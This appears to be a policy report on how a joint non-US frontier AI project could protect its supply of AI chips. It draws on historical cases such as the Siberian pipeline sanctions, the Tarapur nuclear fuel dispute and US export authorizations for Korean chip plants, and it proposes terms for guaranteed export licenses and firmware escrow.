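If half of each supplier's 10% yearly risk comes from the shared event, *c* is 5%, and *q* and *P* are both about 5.3%. Over five years, the project would have a 24% chance of losing both suppliers at least once, compared with 5% if their risks were fully independent. A third supplier exposed to the same event would barely help, reducing the yearly chance of losing every supplier only to 5.0%.

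Nvidia and AMD probably share a large part of the risk. In August 2022 the US government told both companies that they needed licenses to sell their best AI chips to China. In April 2025 it extended the requirement to the weaker chips they had designed for that market, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. The two companies disclosed this within a day or so of each other. Splitting orders between them would not have protected a Chinese customer either time. A war or earthquake in Taiwan would also stop supply from both.

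AMD would still protect the project against problems that affect only Nvidia, such as a defective part like Titan's resistor, a price increase, or a decision to serve other customers first. These problems are common enough to justify a second supplier, but the project should not rely on AMD for protection against a cut-off by the supplier state.

### French rotors for a Siberian pipeline

European governments once defended a second supplier against an American order. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and banned sales of American oil and gas equipment to it. The ban, which took effect on December 30, stopped General Electric (GE) from exporting patented rotors for the compressors on a new gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

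West German, Italian and British companies were building 120 turbines around GE's rotors but had received only about 20 rotors. One other company, the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique, could make them. It had bought a license and all the engineering drawings from GE in 1980, and the Soviet Union had ordered 40 rotors from it in November 1981. Alsthom needed no help from GE to produce them, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982).

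At first France told Washington that it would not undercut the sanctions, and Alsthom did not plan to expand its production, according to the CIA's *Comments on Scope of Sanctions Involving Oil and Gas Equipment Exports*. In June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies and applied it to contracts they had already signed. His administration argued that GE's licensees had agreed to follow US regulations when they sold the technology or products made with it, the Congressional Research Service explains, but Alsthom's managers thought their license restricted only sales of the technology.

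The extension united the allies against the United States. France and Britain ordered their companies to deliver, and West Germany made its approval clear. The CIA believed that most of the companies would have obeyed Washington without those orders. In late August a freighter left Le Havre with three compressors, and the United States banned exports to the two French companies responsible (*Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*). Six British turbines with GE's rotors inside left Glasgow in September (The Christian Science Monitor, *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR*).

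In the United States, the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) defended the sanctions, arguing that they drew attention to the weakness of the Soviet economy and the danger of Europe's depending on Soviet gas. But Reagan lifted them in November 1982, after less than five months of the extended ban.

In August 1982 the CIA expected the new pipeline to start deliveries in late 1985 and reach nearly full volume in 1987, about a year later than without the sanctions. But gas began to flow in early 1984, before all the compressor stations were ready. A pipeline with only some of its compressors can still carry most of its full volume. The Soviet Union also had spare capacity in older pipelines and could have used its own, less reliable turbines.

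The French license worked because Alsthom had the drawings, its own factory and a government that would protect it. Even so, Alsthom could not have replaced GE quickly, because making rotors faster would have required a costly expansion. A government order also could not protect a company from losing American parts. John Brown, the British turbine maker, bought all its rotors from GE and risked bankruptcy whether it obeyed Washington or London.

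A European accelerator designer would be in John Brown's position. The French government could order VSORA to deliver chips to a joint project, but it could not order TSMC to make them or Synopsys to keep supplying software. South Korea could give such an order to a designer, a factory and two memory makers, which would make it the most useful member if governments had to resort to such orders. But Samsung has large investments in the United States that it could lose.

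### A Chinese accelerator for Tianhe-2

China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer shows how long it can take to replace a chip after its supply is cut off. It became the world's fastest computer in June 2013, using Intel processors and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators. Its builders planned to install newer Xeon Phis in 2015 and nearly double its peak speed, to about 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second).

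In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license for chips bound for several Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied, and the department refused. In February 2015 the department added the university that had built Tianhe-2 and three supercomputing centers to the Entity List, saying they had used American components in machines believed to support work on nuclear weapons.

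The university already had a domestic accelerator in development. It announced the chip, later named the Matrix-2000, in July 2015 and hoped to complete the upgrade in 2016. The upgraded machine first appeared in the world ranking in June 2018. Its peak speed was just over 100 petaflops, as planned, and it reached 61.4 petaflops on the standard test, up from 33.9. The Matrix-2000 was slower than the Intel accelerator it replaced, at about 2.5 trillion operations per second instead of 3, so the builders used more of them. They kept the machine's other Intel processors.

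The replacement gave China the performance it had planned, but two to three years late. By then Tianhe-2 had fallen to fourth place. The delay hurt China less than it might have, because Sunway TaihuLight, a separate machine with a Chinese-designed processor, had taken first place in June 2016. A three-year delay would be much more serious for a frontier AI project.

The university had also begun its design before it needed one, an advantage that a new program would lack. Even a domestic design can depend on a foreign factory. In April 2021 the United States added Phytium, a Chinese company that designed processors for later Tianhe machines, to the Entity List, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly stopped taking its orders.

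### IBM's second source for Intel

IBM arranged in advance for a second supplier of the processor in its first personal computer, which went on sale in August 1981. The computer used Intel's 8088, and IBM insisted that another company be able to make the chip. Intel was a fairly small firm and badly wanted the order. In 1982 it signed a ten-year technology exchange agreement with AMD, which let AMD make Intel's processors from Intel's own designs. AMD eventually sold faster versions of the next model, the 80286, than Intel did.

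The arrangement lasted only as long as Intel needed it. When Intel introduced the 80386 in October 1985, it refused to share the design. By then, personal computers depended on Intel's processors, and IBM's competitor Compaq was willing to buy the new one from a single supplier. AMD started arbitration in 1987 but had to develop its own version, which came out in March 1991. AMD's 386 was again slightly faster than Intel's, but customers had waited more than five years for it. The California Supreme Court upheld an award in AMD's favor in December 1994.

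A joint project could ask Nvidia for a similar license, perhaps for Samsung to make Nvidia's chips in South Korea. Nvidia would have little reason to agree. Leicht's coalition would buy the equivalent of about 15% of what Nvidia shipped at the end of 2025. That would make it a large customer, but Nvidia could do without it because others are waiting for the same chips. The contract would also have to cover later generations of chips, or it would soon be as useless as AMD's was for the 386. The US government would have to allow the transfer of the designs, and it could forbid Samsung to use them, as it tried to forbid Alsthom.

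### Buying two kinds of chips from the start

A project can start with chips from more than one supplier, or rely on one and switch if it has to. Relying on one is cheaper if a cut-off never comes, because the staff learn one system, keep one set of spare parts and can use every chip in one large training run. A later switch would not necessarily require a conversion like the one at Bushehr.

Switching takes time even for a very capable company. Meta began running models on AMD chips in 2024 and described large-scale training on them in October 2026. It had to deal with memory faults, monitoring tools less mature than Nvidia's, and chips that produced wrong results without signaling an error. Its rate of training failures had more than halved from its peak but was still higher than on its Nvidia chips. A project that first met these problems during a cut-off would also be a new customer,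 waiting behind AMD's existing customers for chips.

The main drawback of a mixed fleet is that the two kinds of chips do not easily work together on one model. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports training single models across both at up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system, but those models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone in China has trained one model on several kinds of chips, even though developers there have strong reasons to combine them.

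The project could avoid the difficulty by giving each kind of chip its own work. The final training run of a new model may use a fifth or less of the computing used to develop it. The rest goes largely to smaller experiments, tests and fine-tuning, which a second supplier's chips could do. If 20% of the chips came from AMD or Google, the project could still use the other 80% for its largest run, and its engineers would maintain software that worked on both kinds. The project would probably lose a few percent of its computing power to the extra complexity.

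For most projects that cost is worth paying. If the project lost only Nvidia, it could avoid a crisis by changing its purchasing plans, as long as the other supplier had chips to sell. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further, calling the spread of digital infrastructure across like-minded states a core strategic interest. A joint project could act on that by buying some Korean accelerators to run its finished models. These chips would keep arriving if Taiwan's factories stopped, and the orders would give their designers money and experience for a training chip. Washington could still block them, so in an American cut-off the project would have to rely on the chips it already had and on whatever the US government had promised.

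## Have guarantees of supply worked for nuclear fuel?

Of the goods that governments have promised to keep supplying, nuclear fuel is the most similar to AI chips. A few countries enrich most of the world's uranium, exporters need a license to ship it, and enrichment technology can also make material for bombs. In 1963 the United States promised to fuel an Indian power station for 30 years, but it stopped after 17. Governments have since devised several remedies for such failures, but there is no public record of any country having to use one.

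### The promise to Tarapur

General Electric built two reactors at Tarapur, on the coast north of Mumbai, and they started up in 1969. They run on low-enriched uranium, a fuel India could not make. An enrichment plant produces it by raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily, from 0.7% to a few percent.

*The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, reprints the supply agreement. The United States would sell India "all requirements of the Government of India for enriched uranium" at Tarapur, and India would use no other enriched uranium there. A separate article allowed American companies to sell equipment and services only "subject to applicable laws, regulations and licence requirements". The fuel clause had no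 such reservation, so India had good reason to think the promise was firm. But the agreement limited the fuel India could hold to one full load, plus whatever both governments thought necessary for steady operation, so India could not build a large stockpile without American consent.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur. The United States had told India four years earlier not to use American materials in explosives.

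Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a grace period, countries outside the five recognized nuclear powers could get American fuel only if the IAEA inspected all their peaceful nuclear facilities. India accepted inspections at Tarapur and at other plants that used foreign material. It would accept them at the plants it had developed itself only if every other country, including the nuclear powers, accepted the same.

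### How a statute overrode an agreement

The 1978 Act left the Tarapur agreement in place but prevented the US government from carrying it out in the normal way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, had to refuse a license if the buyer failed the new test. The President could overrule the commission, and Congress then had 60 days to overrule the President.

When the grace period ended in March 1980, the commission had not decided whether to license two shipments totaling 38 tons. The exporter had applied in September 1978 and August 1979, before the application deadline. But the executive branch took six months to recommend the first license and almost nine to recommend the second, which it did only after the grace period had ended. In May 1980 the commission decided unanimously that it could not issue either license. State Department lawyers objected that Congress had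 meant to block only applications designed to evade the deadline.

President Jimmy Carter overruled the commission in June. At hearings of the U.S. Senate (1980), Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher argued that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would probably consider itself free of its own promises, including the one not to reprocess Tarapur's used fuel without American consent. He also did not want to alienate India just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, called India's position blackmail. The used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and India claimed it could do as it liked with that fuel after 1993 anyway. Senator Abraham Ribicoff warned that other countries would ask for exemptions too. The House voted to block the shipments, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow them.

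Only one of the two arrived. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament in October 1982 that "a legislation which was passed in 1978 cannot have any effect" on an agreement from 1963, according to Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). He had a good case in international law, under which a state cannot normally use its own legislation to excuse breaking an agreement. But in US law, a later statute overrides an earlier international agreement, and officials must obey the statute. The Tarapur agreement did not provide for arbitration, and an arbitrator could not have issued an export license anyway.

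### France, China and Russia

In July 1982 the US government proposed that France supply the fuel instead, under the 1963 agreement. The US wanted a substitute supplier so that India would keep accepting inspections at Tarapur. France supplied the plant from 1983 to 1993, according to the Indian magazine Frontline.

India had already lost electricity because of the uncertainty. By September 1978 the reactors were running at reduced power to save fuel, and in the 1982 debate a member of parliament put their output at 40–50% of capacity.

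The French supply was also less independent than it looked. An American legal brief, the Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, argued that France was only acting for the United States, which could therefore suspend the French deliveries. The United States did not try this, but in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules, adopted the American condition on inspections, according to Weiss's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*. The condition then applied to nearly all the possible suppliers. France declined to continue its supply beyond October 1993, Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported.

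China, which had not yet joined the group, reportedly sent 30 tonnes of fuel in 1994–95. Russia, which was a member, sent 50 tonnes in 2001, which the US State Department called a violation of Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2006 Russia announced another delivery under a safety exception. Frontline doubted this justification because both reactors had just had a long overhaul and were running smoothly.

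Tarapur therefore kept running for decades after the United States stopped supplying its fuel, because other governments were willing to sell to India and because India had bargaining power over the used fuel.

### The assurances of 2008

India asked for more protection when the United States offered to resume nuclear trade. President George W. Bush promised in July 2005 to seek changes in American law and international rules, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The United States said in the resulting agreement, which took effect in December 2008, that it would support an Indian fuel reserve to "guard against any disruption of supply over the lifetime of India's reactors". India would pay for the reserve and keep it on its own territory, so it would not need anyone's permission to use it. If supplies still failed, the two governments would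 call together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them.

Congress took a narrower view in the Hyde Act of 2006, which cleared the way for the agreement. It wrote that any reserve should be "commensurate with reasonable reactor operating requirements", which suggests much less than a lifetime's supply. The act also made it US policy to discourage other countries from supplying India if US law ended American exports. Bush told Congress in 2008 that the fuel assurances were political commitments and not legally binding. The agreement lets each side apply its own laws and license requirements, a reservation missing from the 1963 fuel clause, so on paper India's second American promise was weaker than its first.

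India gained much more from access to other sellers. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the inspection rule, ending what NTI describes as 34 years of isolation from nuclear trade. Russia soon signed contracts worth more than $700 million to supply fuel, including for Tarapur, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia signs fuel supply contract with India*. India has also bought uranium from Kazakhstan, France and Canada, and has not had to call the friendly suppliers together.

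### Britain's enrichment bond

In 2007 Britain proposed a guarantee that involves no stockpile, which it first called an "enrichment bond" and later a Nuclear Fuel Assurance. The IAEA circulated a model agreement in *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). The supplier state, the buyer's government and the IAEA sign it alongside an ordinary commercial contract, with the text of the export license attached. Once the IAEA's director general confirms that the buyer qualifies, the supplier state must promptly issue the license. It may later suspend or revoke the license only if its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require this.

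That prevents a government from holding up fuel over an unrelated dispute, such as one about trade. It costs almost nothing, because it adds only a promise. But a footnote defines the published standards to include domestic legislation, and the agreement doesn't limit them to those in force at signing, so a new law like the 1978 Act would release the supplier. The assurance lasts at most three years, and the supplier can demand its uranium back if it properly revokes the license. The parties must settle disputes by negotiation unless they agree on another method. There is no public record of any country signing such an agreement.

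### Russia's reserve at Angarsk

Russia keeps 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia, for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) reprints the agreement between Russia and the IAEA, which took effect in early 2011. A country that has lost its supply applies to the IAEA. If inspectors have found no diversion of nuclear material there, and the IAEA's board is not considering any dispute about inspections, the director general can order a delivery without asking the board or Russia. This matters because the board may include the governments that stopped the fuel.

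Russia then ships the uranium to St. Petersburg, where ownership passes to the IAEA and then immediately to the buyer, who pays the market price. Russia bears the costs of the reserve, which was worth about $300 million in 2011.

But until the uranium reaches the port, it belongs to Russia and is on Russian soil. Russia has promised to issue the export license on request but has not issued it in advance, and it can end the agreement on one year's notice. The reserve can protect a country if the United States or France cuts off its supply, but hardly if Russia does. Ukraine had bought 10% of the enrichment center that houses the reserve. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine stopped buying Russian nuclear fuel and turned to the American company Westinghouse.

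### The IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns the other reserve, 90 tonnes of uranium at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan. According to the IAEA, that is enough to fill a large reactor once or to refuel it three times. Russia counts its 120 tonnes as two full loads, but by the IAEA's measure they are about one and a third. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that donors gave $150 million to cover about 20 years of operation. They included the United States, the European Union and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation.

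A country can draw on the bank only if it has lost its supply in exceptional circumstances, cannot buy elsewhere, and accepts IAEA inspections of all its nuclear material. As at Angarsk, the director general decides whether a country qualifies. The country must pay in advance the full cost of restocking the bank.

The donors have no say over a release, but other governments could obstruct one. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* describes a contract with a Russian state company to carry the fuel through Russia. Members of the IAEA's board could also make a country ineligible by opening a dispute about its inspections. The bank has been ready since December 2019, and its host plant says nobody has requested any uranium, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*.

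| | US–India assurances | British bond | Angarsk reserve | IAEA bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the fuel? | India | Nobody; it concerns a license | Russia, until delivery | The IAEA |
| What triggers release? | India's own decision | A supply contract and IAEA confirmation | An order from the IAEA's director general | The same, as a last resort |
| Who can block it? | The US and other suppliers, before India has the fuel | The supplier state, by changing its law | Russia | Kazakhstan, transit countries or the IAEA's board |
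| Size | No agreed figure | Whatever the contract covers, for up to three years | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Cost | Paid by India | Almost nothing | About $300 million of uranium, paid for by Russia | $150 million, from donors |
| Used? | Never invoked | No known signatory | No known release | No requests |

### Why Tarapur would not have qualified

The bond and both reserves require a buyer that is not a recognized nuclear-weapon state to accept inspections of all its peaceful nuclear activities. India refused such inspections in 1980, so none of the three would have helped it.

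Suppliers can defend this condition. Without it, the guarantee would have obliged the United States to keep fueling a country that had just tested a bomb, and no supplier would agree to that. But a buyer must also fear that its supplier will later demand more. In 1963 India satisfied the United States by opening Tarapur to inspection, but 15 years later this was no longer enough. The remedies protect countries that meet the suppliers' current demands, and those countries are the least likely to need them. Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, found it hard to imagine anyone using the Angarsk reserve, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place*.

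Many governments also distrusted the reserves because they suspected that guaranteed fuel was a first step toward taking away their right to enrich uranium. Harvey (2010), in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, thinks they were right about the motive, since the sponsors do want fewer enrichment plants. A joint AI project might meet the same suspicion if it accepted guaranteed American chips and its members then came under pressure to stop designing their own.

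### Uranium and accelerators

A reserve suits uranium better than it suits accelerators. Both fuel reserves store uranium hexafluoride, a compound that keeps for decades and meets a common industry standard. Kazakh and French companies both supplied the IAEA's bank, and a buyer can use uranium from either. A reserve of Nvidia's best data center chips bought in 2019 would hold V100s. A B200 does about 18 times as many 16-bit operations per second as a V100, and Nvidia dropped the V100 from new versions of CUDA in 2025.

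However, uranium is standardized only until a factory turns it into fuel assemblies, which have to fit a particular reactor. Harvey notes that the Angarsk plan did not specify who would make the assemblies. Westinghouse put its first test assemblies into a Russian-designed reactor in Ukraine in 2005, 17 years before Ukraine gave up Russian fuel. The fuel reserves avoid this problem by storing uranium as hexafluoride, one step before the reactor's design matters. A chip's design matters as soon as a factory starts to print the circuits, so there is no equivalent of uranium hexafluoride to store.

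Fuel is also cheap compared with the reactor that burns it, whereas accelerators make up most of what an AI project buys. The $150 million that funds the IAEA's fuel bank for 20 years would buy at most 5,000 Blackwell chips at 2024 prices, less than 0.2% of what Leicht's coalition wants. A reactor also needs about the same amount of fuel every year, while a frontier project needs more and more computing power.

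Spare parts are the exception, because a project needs them in small and fairly steady quantities. An international body could keep a useful stock if it replaced the parts with each generation of machines. It would also need the matching firmware, because chips, unlike uranium, still need support after delivery.

Having a third party own the stock, as the IAEA does in Kazakhstan, would help less with chips than with uranium. The IAEA could buy its uranium from companies outside the United States, but American re-export rules would apply to a chip whoever owned it. The arrangement would work only if the United States had agreed beforehand to transfers between countries, or if each site kept its own share of the stock. It would still reassure the supplier state, which could trust a neutral body more readily than the project itself to count the chips and prevent resale.

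Releasing supplies on written criteria would work well for an AI project too, as would leaving the decision to one official instead of a vote among interested governments. Getting the evidence for that decision would be harder. The IAEA's director general can rely on a yearly finding about whether a country has diverted nuclear material, based on decades of inspections, but nobody makes such a finding for AI chips. Location verification and site visits could provide one, and the job would be much smaller than the IAEA's because the project would have only a few large sites. The criteria would also have to be fixed at signing, so that the supplier state could not later add a demand that the project did not meet.

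Britain's idea of agreeing to licenses in advance may be more useful for chips than for uranium. A reactor needs new fuel only every year or two, so its operator has time to argue about a late license. An AI project needs parts and software updates all the time, and a nine-month delay, like the one for Tarapur's second application, would leave it well behind its competitors. A three-year promise would be too short to cover a four-year purchase and the repairs that follow it. A longer promise would still leave the project exposed to a new act of Congress, as India was in 1978.

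## What would a dependable license guarantee for AI chips contain?

The US government has promised allies a steady supply of chip technology several times in recent years, but each time it kept the power to change its mind. The best-documented promise, to two South Korean companies, lasted a little over two years. A dependable license guarantee, meaning an advance commitment to grant export licenses or not to withdraw them, would have to be an act of Congress, and even that could be repealed by a later Congress.

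### The South Korean plants in China

In China, Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. All three plants need American machines. When the United States restricted exports of such machines to China in October 2022, it quickly gave both companies a waiver, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

A year later BIS expanded their status as "validated end-users", which seemed to give them permanent permission. Validated end-users are foreign sites that can receive listed American goods under one general authorization instead of separate licenses. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) presented the change as a sign of close partnership with South Korea. Companies with this status had to use the goods only for civilian purposes, get US approval of their customers,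 protect the technology and accept regular reviews. Fortune (2023) called it an "indefinite waiver" and quoted a senior South Korean official, Choi Sang-mok, who said his country's most significant semiconductor trade issues "have been resolved".

On August 29, 2025, under a new president, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew the authorizations. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called them a "Biden-era loophole" that put American companies at a disadvantage. BIS intended to grant licenses for what the plants needed to keep operating, but not for expansion or upgrades. The rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), took effect on December 31 and did not require a public comment period. BIS estimated that it would lead to 1,000 more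 license applications a year. BIS did not accuse the companies of breaking a condition in either document.

BIS gave the companies 120 days to obtain new licenses, and they needed nearly all of that time. Reports that Washington had approved shipments for 2026 came just before the old status ended (The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC received a similar one-year license for its Nanjing plant, so its suppliers did not have to apply individually (Cao, 2025, *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*).

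The annual licenses limit quantities and exclude expansion and upgrades, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). In early November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating its license to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027, with less than two months left on its current license.

SK hynix also wanted a license to put machines in an empty hall at Dalian. The profits would have helped its American subsidiary, Solidigm, build two plants in New York State for about $45 billion. Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick appeared eager to find a solution, but Kessler, the head of BIS, did not want more American machines going to China for expansion. The department never formally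 refused the license, but it still had not granted it on December 4, when Solidigm dropped the New York plan, partly because of a weak market for flash memory (The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026)).

Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that Samsung and SK Hynix are raising their spending on equipment in China through 2027, even though access to Western machines is becoming less predictable. Samsung told Reuters that it was modernizing in close cooperation with Washington (Коммерсантъ, *Reuters*, 2026). The main motive is probably demand for AI, but a company that must renew its license every year also has good reason to buy early.

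A joint AI project's data centers in Germany or Canada would worry US officials much less than a chip plant in China. But BIS said it ended the authorizations out of fairness to American competitors, and that reason could apply to a customer anywhere, including a joint project designed to compete with American AI companies.

### The Gulf states' chip agreements

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia negotiated directly for AI chips. In May 2025 President Donald Trump and the UAE's president announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of planned power, about as much as Leicht's whole project would draw. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

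In return, the UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules with American ones. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment from its systems to satisfy the US government.

Even with the agreement, the chips still needed an export license. Nearly five months later, most were still held up because some American officials worried that they might be diverted to China and Lutnick wanted the Emirati investments settled first. The Commerce Department approved some shipments for American companies in the autumn. In November it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance, granted six months after the agreement was announced, was about a third of its reported quota for one year.

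Two governments that Washington trusts less than it trusts Germany did get chips under these agreements. But the United States treated each license as a new chance to bargain. A project that depends on a construction schedule needs the license to be issued automatically once the project has met the conditions.

### What Pax Silica offers

Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, semiconductors and AI, cannot guarantee anyone chips because its framework is not binding. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, according to The Jerusalem Post. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects and are expected to move toward common export controls and rely less on adversaries. South Korea's membership did not get SK Hynix its license for Dalian.

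The demands on members may be growing. In a draft letter that Reuters saw, the State Department warns members they may not also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The target is a rival Chinese organization, which Kazakhstan has also joined. But the letter does not mention China, and an American official could apply the same words to a European, Canadian and Australian project to build frontier AI without the United States.

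### A standing authorization and narrow grounds for ending it

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend "negotiated access guarantees" as one layer of protection for countries that depend on foreign AI. For chips, the first clause would grant a standing authorization, similar to the one Samsung and SK Hynix lost. It would name the project's sites and let them receive accelerators, network equipment, parts, software and technical advice without separate licenses. It would also cover transfers between sites and access for the project's foreign employees. BIS already has a model in the validated end-user program it created for data centers in 2024.

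The project's sites in close allies mostly need no license today, so a guarantee against losing existing permissions would give them little protection. The authorization must also satisfy any license requirement that the United States introduces later.

The second clause would limit the reasons for revocation. Four seem enough:

- The project has let chips, or substantial computing power, reach a country or company on a list fixed at signing.
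- It has used the chips for a purpose that the agreement forbids, such as designing nuclear weapons.
- It has refused an inspection.
- A hostile force has taken over a site, or is about to.

The listed grounds for revoking the license would not include the commercial interests of American companies or "a foreign policy interest", which is enough under current rules. The grounds would apply to each site separately, so smuggling in one country would not stop repairs in another. Such a clause can easily fail. The British nuclear fuel bond, for example, allowed revocation under "published" standards that the supplier state could rewrite.

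### Notice, repairs and updates

The South Korean companies' 120-day period ended on a fixed date, whether or not they had a replacement license. A better clause would keep the old authorization in force until the supplier state had decided on the new one. Six months' notice might be reasonable for new accelerators. The supplier state could still pause deliveries immediately if it had evidence of diversion, but for no more than 30 days and only once on the same evidence.

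Parts and updates need a much longer guarantee. A project that has bought accelerators in good faith should be able to maintain them for as long as it uses them, say seven years from delivery, even if the supplier state refuses to sell it more accelerators. This poses little security risk to the supplier state, because replacing a broken chip does not add computing power. The project could return the broken chip to prove that it was not building up a hidden stock.

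The guarantee would not require Nvidia to provide this support, so the project's contract with the company should cover the same period and set fixed response times.

### Depositing the source code and signing keys

Companies that depend on another firm's software often have a neutral third party hold the source code in escrow and release it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing support. A joint AI project could ask for the same protection for firmware, but the source code alone would not help, because the project's chips reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature.

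Nvidia would have good reason to refuse to deposit its signing keys. Anyone who obtained the key for a chip model could sign malicious firmware that every chip of that model would accept, including those in American military computers. In February 2022 hackers stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates for Windows software, and within days criminals were using them to disguise malware. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them.

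A separate key for the project would be safer. A chip checks signatures using data permanently burned into it during manufacture. Nvidia could burn a second key into the project's chips so that they accept firmware signed with either key. All other chips would reject the project's firmware. AMD already lets server makers burn their own keys into its server processors. The project would have to agree on this with Nvidia before the factory made the chips, and Nvidia would probably charge a lot for the extra engineering and testing.

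No single person or government should be able to use the second key. The depositary could divide it into five parts, held in different countries, so that any three holders together could sign an update. A thief with one part could not sign an update, and a repair could go ahead even if two governments refused.

The depositary should also be outside the US, somewhere like Switzerland, because the US government could order an American one not to release anything. Sending the code there is an export, which the guarantee would have to authorize at the start. Nvidia would have to deposit every new version along with the tools and documents needed to build it. The depositary should then build the firmware itself and run it on a spare accelerator. Without such tests, the project might discover in a crisis that the deposit was incomplete, like the German parts at Bushehr that came without manuals.

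Even a perfect deposit leaves the project without Nvidia's engineers. The project's staff might need months to learn to change the firmware safely, and they would probably only close security holes and make replacement parts work, though that is still far more than they could do without the key.

### Prepaid chips and damages

Paying in advance helps a buyer get chips in a shortage, but it also gives the buyer more to lose. After Russia annexed Crimea, France refused to deliver two Mistral-class warships that Russia had largely paid for. France returned about €950 million in 2015 and sold the ships to Egypt. Turkey did worse in the American-led F-35 fighter program. It was a partner and made hundreds of the aircraft's parts, but the United States expelled it in 2019 for buying Russian air defense missiles. Turkey said it had paid about $1.4 billion for aircraft it never received.

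A joint project should therefore pay into an account held by a neutral bank, which would release the money as chips arrived at the sites. The supplier state would also promise not to stop chips that had left the factory, unless it had evidence of diversion.

Refunds would not compensate for buildings left without chips or for a model that came too late. American law does offer some protection when a new law breaks a government contract. In the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting rules, which Congress abolished in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the law but that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. In 2000, the Court ordered the government to return $156 million to two oil companies because a new law had kept them from using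 the offshore drilling rights they had bought.

These cases suggest that the promise should be in a contract with the project's operating company as well as in an agreement between governments, because the Court of Federal Claims, which hears such claims, generally cannot hear those based on a treaty. The contract should explicitly make the United States bear the risk of changes in its own law, since the government can otherwise argue that a general law passed for the public good is not a breach. Setting a fixed sum for compensation would avoid years of argument over what a frontier model might have earned. Federal officials may not promise unlimited payments without authority from Congress.

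Damages would not replace the chips if nobody else could sell them. The main value of damages is to make officials consider the cost before they act. That effect would be limited because the money would come from a general government fund, not the Commerce Department's budget.

### Approval by Congress

BIS could grant the standing authorization by regulation, but a later head of BIS could revoke it just as easily. An act of Congress could prevent the executive branch from withdrawing the guarantee on other grounds. It would have to explicitly set aside several existing powers, including the power to revoke licenses without notice and the president's power to restrict trade after declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Presidents used the 1977 act to keep the export control system running for most of the years from 1994 to 2018, while the ordinary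 export law had lapsed.

The act should also let the project and its suppliers challenge BIS's decisions in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts those decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, which leaves a customer with weaker arguments, such as constitutional ones.

Congress cannot stop a future Congress from overriding a license guarantee, but it can make an accidental override less likely. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules, provides that later laws override it only if they do so expressly. A guarantee could contain the same provision. Courts treat such provisions as a guide to what Congress meant, so a future export law that did not mention the project would probably leave the guarantee in force.

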